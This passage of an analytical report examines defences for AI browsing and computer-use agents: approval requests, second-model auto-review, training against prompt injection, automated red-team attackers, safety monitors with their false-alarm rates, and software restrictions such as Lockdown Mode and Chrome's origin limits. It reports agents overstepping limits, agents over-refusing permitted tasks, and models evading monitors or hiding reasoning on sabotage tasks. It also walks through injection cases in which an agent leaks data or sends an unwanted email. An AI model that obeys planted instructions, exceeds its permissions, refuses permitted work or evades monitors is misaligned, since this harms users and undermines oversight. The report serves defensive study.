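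Others accept that badly designed requests fail but think better ones can work. One proposal is to ask less often. *Options, Not Clicks* tests Conleash, a tool that skips the request when an action falls within limits the user has already set. When Conleash's decision was to ask the user and a model-based system reached a different decision, all 16 participants preferred to trust Conleash. This result shows which system people preferred, but it doesn't show whether they would catch more errors with it.

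Another proposal is to ask the user to check at a better time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes the usual practice as letting the agent run from start to finish before the user inspects the result. By then, an early mistake may have spoiled everything that followed. In the shoe example, the agent could ask the user to check the size before it fills in the delivery form, while the choice is still fresh and easy to change. But each extra request tries the user's patience, so moving one request earlier is safer than adding five.

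Clearer requests might help too. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could undo an action, and saving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agent show which parts of the page it inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses a harder case, where each action looks acceptable but the sequence is not. It proposes a display that links the current request to the earlier steps and their combined consequences.

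The case for fewer requests is stronger. Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked, for example before placing an order. People may keep paying that attention to a browsing agent that asks once per purchase, but probably not to a coding agent that asks every minute.

Clearer requests help less than one might expect. Participants liked much of the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed, which was clearer than the original, but they still missed 11 of 24 errors. Clear presentation helps when the mistake is visible in the request, such as a wrong recipient. If the agent has misunderstood the price list, a clear summary based on that mistake will look convincing.

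### Letting a second model review the requests

OpenAI's answer to approval fatigue is to let a model answer most of the requests. Auto-review, introduced in the previous section for its refusals, works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*:

1. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do routine things without approval.
2. When it wants to do something beyond those limits, it submits a request.
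3. A second Codex agent reads a condensed record of the session and the proposed action, but not the first agent's private reasoning.
4. The reviewer approves or rejects the action and gives its reasons. After a rejection, the first agent must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user.
5. If the reviewer rejects three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, the software interrupts the agent.

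The user can overrule a rejection, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again and may still reject it.

In the sample of 10,000 actions, Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven rejections and asked the user after the other three. The user therefore had to make three decisions instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues estimate the overall reduction at roughly 200-fold.

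They also tested the reviewer on artificial examples of an agent going too far, such as sending data where it shouldn't or making an irreversible change. It rejected 90.3% of these, and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. The 90.3% is not directly comparable with the 54% of errors that people caught in the Magentic-UI study, because the reviewer was looking for dangerous actions, which are often recognisable from the command itself, while the people were looking for wrong answers.

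OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra has the most relevant results for computer use. It compares Sol's and Astra's scores with and without Auto-review on the internal safety benchmark from the first section.

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Auto-review was associated with a fall of about 80% for Sol and 25% for Astra (lower is better). Some of this may have other causes, because OpenAI used a simpler research setup for the first column, without Auto-review or the usual confirmation policy. OpenAI notes that the more complex setup in Codex can change a model's underlying error rate. It doesn't give the number of runs, so the small improvement for Astra could be noise.

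The table also shows that Astra, the better model, made fewer errors without the reviewer than Sol made with it. Auto-review looks most useful for a model that often oversteps. As models improve, the remaining errors may be ones that are also hard for a second model to recognise.

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but people can fool it. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not be treated as a guarantee of security. A model hiding its intentions could also write a request that looked harmless. The participants in *Options, Not Clicks* seem to have similar reservations, since 14 of the 16 said they would let a model decide when to ask them, but only for low-stakes tasks.

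The reviewer's coverage of browsing is also incomplete. It can decide whether Codex may open a new website, but requests to operate another app on the user's computer still go to the user. The reviewer checks only actions that need approval. If Codex already has permission to use a shop's website and adds the wrong size of shoe to the basket, that action needs no further approval, so the reviewer doesn't check it.

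## Training and monitoring against malicious web pages

Auto-review acts after the agent has chosen an action that needs approval. Two other defences act earlier, when the agent reads a hostile page. Developers train the agent to ignore planted instructions, and they run a separate monitor that can pause the agent. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists training and monitoring as separate layers, and confirmation as one of the barriers that remain if both fail.

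Suppose a customer review on the shoe shop's page contains text planted to make the agent pass on the user's home address. If training works, the agent ignores the request and picks a size after reading the review. Otherwise, it can leak the address, buy the right shoes and report that all went well, so the user may never find out. A monitor can still stop the leak if it detects the attack, but it may also stop the agent on a harmless page.

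### Early results by type of attack

Operator's results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much mitigations improved on an unprotected model. OpenAI tested the agent on 31 scenarios that had each fooled an older version of the model. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible 62% of the time. Adding instructions to the prompt alone cut this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible 23% of the time.

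Older versions had failed on every scenario, so a high starting rate was almost inevitable. Only one of the remaining cases seriously worried OpenAI, and the monitor caught it. The 23% therefore probably overstates the harm these attacks could do. It also gives little idea of how Operator would have handled new attacks, because the set included only known ones.

Six months later, OpenAI published figures on how often ChatGPT agent resisted each type of attack.

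| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, original model | Operator, o3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on both of the separate data-theft tests. It scored 78% on one, compared with Operator's 80%, and 67% on the other, compared with 75%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so the first difference could easily be noise, but the second is less likely to be. In the second test, the attacker tried to make the agent retrieve private information, such as a document in another signed-in account, and send it out. About a third of those attempts worked against ChatGPT agent.

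These tests covered the model alone, without the product's monitors, confirmations and other protections, but they are still a good reason to distrust a single overall score. An agent can ignore stray instructions 95% of the time and still be worse at protecting the user's files. OpenAI generated the text-browser examples artificially but based the visual-browser tests on scenarios that human testers had found, so the text browser's 99.5% score isn't evidence that text is safer than screenshots.

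### Automated attackers

Developers have long relied on red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and report what works. People are good at this but slow, and they can't write attacks in the quantity that training needs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that does the job instead. In outline, it works like this:

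1. The attacking model receives a harmful aim and proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent to see how it would react, and returns the agent's actions and its private reasoning.
3. The attacking model revises its attempt and tries again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to successful attacks.
5. OpenAI trains the browser agent against the best attacks, concentrating on those that still work.

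OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the private reasoning. According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In its published example, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the attacks to improve the monitoring around the model.

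OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. GPT-Red is an attacking model that learns by self-play, training alongside a group of defending models. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't win by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger attacks to keep earning rewards.

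OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in test environments recreated from earlier research. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while the humans found one in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how much time or how many attempts each side had. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to sell expensive items for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

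The vending machine matters little, but the method should worry anyone who relies on keeping an agent's design secret, because GPT-Red had only a description of the system and a close imitation to practise on. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red from the public to prevent misuse, but other people can train attackers too, though with less computing power and without access to the agent's private reasoning.

OpenAI used early versions of GPT-Red to train its models from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the finished version to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

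That 0.05% is the rate for direct injections, in which the user tries to override the instructions of OpenAI or the developer. Malicious web pages are indirect injections, which succeeded much more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol, the largest model in the family, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

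This evidence is somewhat circular, because a model trained against GPT-Red should be good at resisting GPT-Red. OpenAI partly addresses this by testing in environments it kept out of training, but a different attacker may use different methods. OpenAI also says that as it scaled up self-play, it found new threats that could break existing models. It says the extra training left its models' general abilities intact and did not make them refuse legitimate requests, which, if true, means they are not safer merely because they do less.

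### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra. In its internal tests of indirect injection, OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means the average attack success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Another test in the same card more closely resembles an encounter with a hostile web page. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task that included a simulated message board, where earlier posts encouraged the agent to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. The models found the board in almost every run, as OpenAI intended. Sol engaged with it in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's 52% is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary browsing,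 but the revisions don't easily explain the difference between the models.

OpenAI also published a result from Gray Swan, an outside firm that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents, then tests other models with attacks that succeeded. The attackers' aims include stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. On 1,810 of these attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

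The outside test also found a large improvement, though a smaller one than OpenAI's internal test did. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's rates would imply a 44% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts against Sol and only 3% against Astra. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded less often than this against Sol and more often against Astra. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so their results need not match, but one would expect this pattern if part of Astra's internal gain came from familiarity with OpenAI's own attacker. The Gray Swan figure is the better rough guide to how Astra would perform against unfamiliar attackers.

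### Anthropic's and Google's figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains the most detailed results for a browser agent. Anthropic ran the model in Claude Cowork on 110 test environments that it had not used in training, with ten attempts in each. In every environment, the agent was certain to encounter an attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, spread over 10 of the 110 scenarios, all of which Anthropic rates as low-severity. With auto mode on, none succeeded. In auto mode, mentioned in the first section, a classifier checks each action, and what Anthropic calls probes inspect incoming content for signs of an injection before the model acts on it. Cowork always runs the probes, so the 2.64% rate doesn't apply to its users.

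Zero failures in 110 scenarios is an excellent result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% in similar scenarios. Anthropic's testers also reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, instead of developing new ones against Fable 5.1. An attacker who could experiment on the current product might do better.

With the safeguards off, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in attempts where an older model had taken over from Fable 5.1. Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's requests for dangerous material on cybersecurity and biology, and passes the ones it blocks to an older model. This happened in about 16% of attempts. From those shares, the attack success rate works out at about 12% when an older model took over and under 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the task alone. The screening apparently made the attacks more likely to succeed, although the attempts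 that triggered it may also have contained stronger attacks. On the Gray Swan attacks, switching models made no noticeable difference.

On that benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, rising to 4.1% in scenarios where the agent operates a graphical interface. The closest figure for Google, from the same comparison, is 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result for any non-Anthropic model. Most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. The Google figure is for the model, and the test may not have included the protections that Gemini in Chrome adds.

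| Model and test | What the rate counts | Protections in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | Each attempt | not given | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | "Safeguards-enabled" version | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | Whatever the public version includes | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 | General filters, none specific to injection | 1.0% |
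| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's browser test | Each attempt | No probes or action classifier | 2.64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's browser test | Each attempt | Auto mode | 0% |

Most rankings of the companies based on a table like this would be wrong, because each company tested against different attacks. Astra's 0.21% and Fable 5.1's 2.64% both count single attempts, but OpenAI's attacks came from its own automated attacker and cover several kinds of agents, while Anthropic's came from professional testers and cover only browsing. A low rate can result from a strong model or from weak attacks, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

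The Gray Swan rows are closer to a fair comparison, though OpenAI reports on 1,810 attacks and Anthropic on 1,804, and the protections differ. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting, so those models later do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore leaves out any model that the competitions had targeted. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.0% and 8.5%, so Fable 5.1 probably resists these particular attacks better than Astra.

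Comparisons over time are also unreliable because the tests change. The Decoder reported a score of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark when the model came out. Anthropic's September system card gives it 4.8%, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks. Anthropic's browser test has changed as well. Anthropic earlier tested its Chrome extension with an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, which is a different challenge from a fixed set of attacks. Fable 5.1 is now one version behind, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with its own system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

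The strength of the attacker can matter more than anything else in the table. Gray Swan built an automated attacker for coding agents and later trained a stronger version on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, the stronger version raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1. It had trained on the test scenarios, an advantage real criminals rarely have, and the results may not carry over from coding to browsing. Still, Opus 5 was the same model in both tests, and the 2.68% result alone would have made it look robust.

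### Why a low average is not a guarantee

An attacker rarely stops after one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19%.

| Independent attempts | At 3.77% each (GPT-5.6 Sol) | At 0.21% each (GPT-6 Astra) |
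|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 44% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 330 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 88% |

The 0.21% in the table is the chance that an attack succeeds once an agent reads it. The risk of visiting a website is lower, because most pages contain no attack. But a low success rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker, who can send one email to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost, as Anthropic points out in its card. At 0.21%, about two of every thousand agents that read the email would obey it.

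Repeated attack attempts do not succeed independently of one another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would imply 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

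This is because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has broken the weak ones, the rest mostly withstand further attempts. Anthropic's computer-use test, in which an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, shows the same pattern. Against Fable 5, 2.5% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread evenly, the attacker would have broken practically every scenario, but it broke only six. Against Opus 5, all five successful attempts were in a single scenario.

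So the 19% is probably too high for a scenario picked at random, but far too low for one where the agent has a real weakness, because there the attacker may succeed on the first or second try. Such weaknesses are hard to see in an average. For example, only two of the 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in this test succeeded (0.07%), but they were in different scenarios, so an attacker who kept trying had found a way into one scenario in seven.

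Progress on this kind of test has nevertheless been fast. VentureBeat reported in February that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If those tests resembled Anthropic's current one, the share of scenarios an attacker could break with 200 tries fell from more than half to one in seven within about seven months.

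### The monitor and its false alarms

A monitor can catch an attack that training has failed to stop. OpenAI's monitor for Operator checked the screen for injections and paused the agent when it flagged one. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged 76 of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions (99% recall) and that 90% of its flags were real attacks (precision). The attempt it missed was a borderline case that did not succeed against Operator.

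Those attacks were not entirely new to the monitor's developers. OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, after one red-teaming session had turned up new attacks. This speed is an advantage over training, which requires a new version of the model. But the 99% seems to measure recall after the monitor had been updated for the new attacks, so the 79% may be closer to what a user can expect on the day a new kind of attack appears.

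OpenAI deliberately tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible, which tends to produce false alarms. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, it flagged 46:

46 / 13,704 ≈ 0.34% per screen

A false alarm rate of about one in 300 screens could still interrupt many long tasks, because Operator took a new screenshot after every action and a long task could easily involve 100 of them. If each screen carried an independent 0.34% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 screens would be 1 − 0.9966¹⁰⁰, or about 29%. The true share of interrupted sessions is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags a harmless newsletter will flag it again each time the agent scrolls.

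Whether a user should take a pause seriously depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one screen in 10,000 is malicious. Among 10,000 screens, the monitor would almost certainly flag the malicious one, and it would also flag about 34 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Only one pause in 35, or about 3%, would be real. The answer changes a great deal with the assumption:

| Malicious screens | Share of pauses that are real |
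|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |

This is consistent with the 90% precision that OpenAI reported, because precision depends on the share of screens in a test that are attacks, and OpenAI's test must have had a far higher share than normal browsing does. With a false-alarm rate of 0.34%, about one screen in 34 would have to be malicious for 90% of pauses to be responses to real attacks. OpenAI gives no estimate of how often Operator met an actual attack, so one in 10,000 is only an illustration. Attacks would have to be more than 30 times as common as that before even half the pauses were responses to real ones.

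A monitor with 3% precision can still be worth having if false alarms are rare, since each one takes only a few seconds of the user's time. The danger is that someone who has dismissed 34 pointless warnings will probably dismiss the next one too, for the same reasons that people stop reading approval requests. The pause works best if the warning shows the suspicious text, so that the user has something to judge.

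In Anthropic's newer results, adding a monitor to a trained model helped greatly in some tests and not at all in another. In the browser test, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to zero. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut it from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the computer-use test, the probes made no difference, since the two attacks that succeeded against the model also got past them. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to defeat both of its layers, because one inspects incoming content and the other inspects outgoing actions. That is a sound design, but the failure rates can't be multiplied together, because an injection that reads like an ordinary part of the page may get past the agent and the probe for the same reason.

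Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates with these figures, which makes them harder to interpret, because a monitor that blocked every page would also score zero. OpenAI's figures for Operator are almost two years old and describe a product that no longer exists, but they are more useful in one respect because they cover false alarms.

A monitor can also watch the agent instead of the page. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use in its products. In principle, this could catch an agent that has started to follow an attacker's instructions, even if nobody recognised the page as hostile. However, OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings are a reason not to rely too heavily on monitors that read the agent's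 reasoning, although they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection and don't show that a browser agent following injected instructions would hide what it was doing.

### Hardening without a guarantee

OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 post on Atlas that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and that its nature "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". This is because the text on the screen is unlabelled, so which text the agent acts on depends on a trained model's judgement, not on a rule that someone could check in advance.

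The same post argues for continual hardening. OpenAI argues that it can find attacks before criminals do because it has more computing power, knows its own defences and can read the agent's private reasoning. It can then train the agent against each new class of attack and update the monitors. Attacks become harder and more expensive to develop, and fewer are profitable. Ordinary computer security works in much the same way, and people use browsers every day even though nobody has proved them safe.

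The results since then mostly support OpenAI. Attack success fell from Sol to Astra on both OpenAI's own tests and Gray Swan's, and Anthropic's models have also improved. OpenAI's claim to be ahead of outsiders is the weaker part of its argument, because an attacker needs only one class of attack that the defender hasn't dealt with. Attacks that members of the public wrote for a competition still had an 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra within 15 tries. When no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reported Anthropic's view that the model was nearly immune in the company's own software. In the September browser test, with the safeguards off, attacks succeeded against the same model in 7 of 110 scenarios.

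Hardening also leaves a gap between the invention of a new attack and its fix. OpenAI advised Atlas users to browse logged out whenever a task didn't need their accounts, and to give the agent a specific job instead of telling it to handle their email however it saw fit.

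## Limits on what the agent can reach

Restricting what an agent can reach limits the damage it can do if it is deceived. The restriction still works when training fails to prevent the deception and monitoring fails to detect it. In logged-out mode, for example, the agent can't send mail from the user's account, even if it follows a malicious page's instructions.

Restrictions also limit the agent's own mistakes. An agent that can't send email can't send a payslip to the wrong person, but it also can't help with tasks that require sending email.

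### Injection as social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for limiting the damage attacks can do. It observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. Early injections gave the agent orders. As models learned to ignore those, attackers began to make the harmful action look like part of the agent's task. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that aimed to extract an employee's name and address from a user's email, and it worked half the time in testing.

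According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such attacks, because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so it gives the worker rules to follow and also uses software to cap refunds, so that a successful lie costs little. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls should apply to a person in the agent's position, and build those.

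OpenAI decides where to put controls by looking for a source and a sink, both of which an attacker needs. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. In the shoe example, the source is a planted customer review, and the sink is any form that could send the user's home address to the attacker. Restricting the sink is usually more practical, because the agent may need to read reviews to choose a shoe.

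The comparison with refunds works less well for private information, because a company can cap a refund at £20, but a single leaked medical letter may be all an attacker wants. An attack that fools an agent may also work on thousands of copies of it, while a lie that fools one support worker may fail on the next. Both differences are reasons to restrict agents more tightly than people in the same job.

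### What software enforces and what the model decides

Some restrictions are rules in ordinary software, which hold whatever the model believes. Others depend on the model's judgement.

| Restriction | What it limits | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked websites | Where the agent can go | Software |
| Refused tasks | Which jobs the agent accepts | The model's judgement |
| Logged-out mode | Which accounts the agent can use | Software, until the user approves a sign-in |
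| Network limits | What the agent's code can fetch or send | Software |
| Disabled memory | What the agent knows from earlier chats | Software |
| Link approval | Which addresses the agent can open by itself | Software, with the user deciding unclear cases |

**Refused tasks** are the least dependable of these. Operator refused 94% of artificial high-risk requests. For high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, OpenAI reports refusal rates of 92% for the original Operator, 98% for the later version based on o3, and 89% for its successor, ChatGPT agent. A list of blocked websites doesn't get worse when a company changes the model. Agents can also refuse tasks unnecessarily. On a test developed for ChatGPT, OpenAI found that Operator avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. The company had deliberately made Operator cautious for its first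 release.

**Blocking websites** is a firmer limit, but OpenAI's blocklists for Operator and ChatGPT agent covered sites associated with harmful or illegal activity. These lists mainly restrain users with bad intentions and do little against malicious instructions in a comment on an ordinary shop's page. Businesses could ask OpenAI to block more domains for their staff.

Anthropic has used blocking more directly to limit damage. In the 2025 pilot of its Chrome extension, it blocked financial services altogether, eWeek reported. The pilot's safeguards together cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, but those figures don't show how much blocking contributed. Anthropic now has Claude ask for permission before opening financial sites, and blocks adult sites and known sources of pirated content. It warns that it has probably missed some sites in these categories.

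**Logged-out mode** was a setting in the Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* defines it as browsing without existing cookies and without access to any account unless the user specifically approves it. Even outside this mode, the Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps on the computer. Logged-out mode protects accounts but not information the user puts in the request. If the user types in a home address so that the agent can compare delivery times, a deceived agent can still reveal it.

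The mode was no longer available after OpenAI withdrew Atlas. ChatGPT's cloud browser offers similar protection because OpenAI keeps it separate from the browser on the user's own device. But its logins persist between tasks, so the protection weakens each time the user logs in to another account. Brave, another browser maker, similarly runs its agent in a separate profile with its own cookies and logins.

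ChatGPT agent could run code in a terminal, but OpenAI let the terminal fetch only images, certain datasets and related information. The agent could still type into forms in its visual browser, which this limit did not cover. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that a prompt injection could not extract what it stored about the user. OpenAI described both restrictions as launch measures that it might revisit.

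**Link approval** deals with a less obvious leak. Opening a link sends the website the full address, and an address can contain private information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that works like this:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses it finds on the public web.
2. Before the agent loads an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the record.
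3. If the address is there, the agent can load it, since a public address is unlikely to contain this user's secrets.
4. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites too weak, because a trusted site can redirect the visitor to an untrusted one. It also worried that a strict list would produce frequent warnings and teach people to click through them. The check is meant only to stop leaks through the web address itself. A well-known public page can pass it and still contain a prompt injection.

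### Google's design for Chrome

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so that a malicious page can't read the bank account open in another tab. An agent that can read and act on both sites could carry information between them. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google plans to keep that separation when an agent is using the browser.

Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. An origin is roughly one website as the browser identifies it. The agent may only read from origins in the read-only set, but may read, click and type on those in the read-writable set. For the shoe purchase, a review site could be read-only, so the agent could read the reviews but not click or type there. The shop could be read-writable. The user's bank would be in neither set, so Chrome would never show it to the agent. Chrome would also hide advertisements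 embedded in the shop's page if they came from unrelated origins.

The planning model, which reads web pages and chooses the next step, can add an origin only if a gating function with no access to web content approves it. Google's other main check, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that reviews each proposed action before Chrome carries it out, using only metadata about the action. It vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planning model tries a different plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures.

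Chrome enforces these boundaries in software, but it still relies on a model, a version of the critic, to judge whether a new website is relevant to the task. A malicious page can't pass instructions to this model directly. Other parts follow fixed rules. If the agent writes a web address itself, Chrome restricts it to known public addresses, much as OpenAI does. Chrome also checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, and asks the user before the agent opens them.

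The critic's limited view makes it harder to deceive but, as Parker acknowledges, also gives it less information for judging actions. It should easily reject a bank transfer during a search for shoes, but a harmful action that resembles the task is harder to detect. If the user has asked for replies to several emails, sending a reply fits the goal, and the critic may not have enough context to detect that this reply contains something private. Google Cloud later described the critic more confidently than Parker did, writing that it vetoes an action "instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent. Google tests the whole system with automated attacks, but Parker gives no success rates, so the argument for the design is theoretical.

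The first version was also less strict than the full design because it tracked only the read-writable set. It limited where the agent could act but did not apply the separate limit on what it could read. Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the boundaries.

### Lockdown Mode

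OpenAI's strictest setting shows what it costs to rely on fixed rules. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business and institutional plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The aim is to stop the last stage of a data theft, when the information leaves. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting turns off or limits:

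- Web browsing uses only cached copies of pages, which may be out of date.
- Agent mode and deep research don't work at all.
- ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, can't access the network.
- On personal accounts, apps lose live access to outside services and the ability to make changes where these conflict with the setting's protections. Shopping agents are unavailable.

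With cached browsing, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so even a completely deceived model can't send data to an attacker by visiting a page.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the model from reading injected instructions, so one planted in a cached page or an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer. Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing continue to work, and the coding tool Codex keeps its network access. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting prevents all data leaks, because enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques may still allow them. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported a flaw that allowed data to leak despite the setting. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18.

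OpenAI's list still includes agent mode, which the company has retired, and doesn't mention the cloud browser that replaced it. A rule that allows only cached pages should exclude all live browsing, but anyone who depends on the setting would want OpenAI to confirm this.

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also deceive. He argues that data theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one prevents the theft, and he thinks the last is by far the easiest to remove without making the product much less useful.

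Blocking the ways data can be sent out works better for a chatbot than for a browser agent, since almost anything an agent does on a live website can send data out. An agent can also cause harm without leaking data, for example by deleting the wrong messages. Lockdown Mode prevents that kind of harm mainly by switching the agent off.

Willison also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI has never claimed that they do. In its March post, OpenAI wrote that most of the data-theft attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that the link check is for cases where the model complies. Lockdown Mode is for people who can't accept the remaining risk.

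### Sorting an inbox under each restriction

A user might ask an agent to sort a crowded inbox by labeling newsletters, archiving receipts and drafting replies to anything urgent. In February 2026, OpenAI made the Atlas agent more persistent on tedious tasks such as going through hundreds of emails, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. OpenAI also illustrates the danger of this kind of work with an example in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight messages and it sends bank statements to an attacker.

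Email is a hard case because one website has all three parts of Willison's trifecta. The messages are private, strangers can write to the inbox, and the account can send mail to anyone. The table below assumes that an injection has deceived the agent and that other safeguards, such as confirmation, have failed.

| Restriction | Effect on the task | What the deceived agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
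| Every website blocked except email | The agent can sort, but can't follow a link to check a delivery date | Send or delete mail |
| Refused tasks | None, since sorting email isn't a high-risk task | Send or delete mail |
| Logged-out mode | The agent can't open the inbox | Nothing in the inbox |
| Network limits on the terminal | None, since the agent works in the browser | Send or delete mail |
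| Disabled memory | The user has to explain which senders matter | Send or delete mail, but not reveal old chats |
| Link approval | The agent can sort, but many links in emails need a warning | Send or delete mail |
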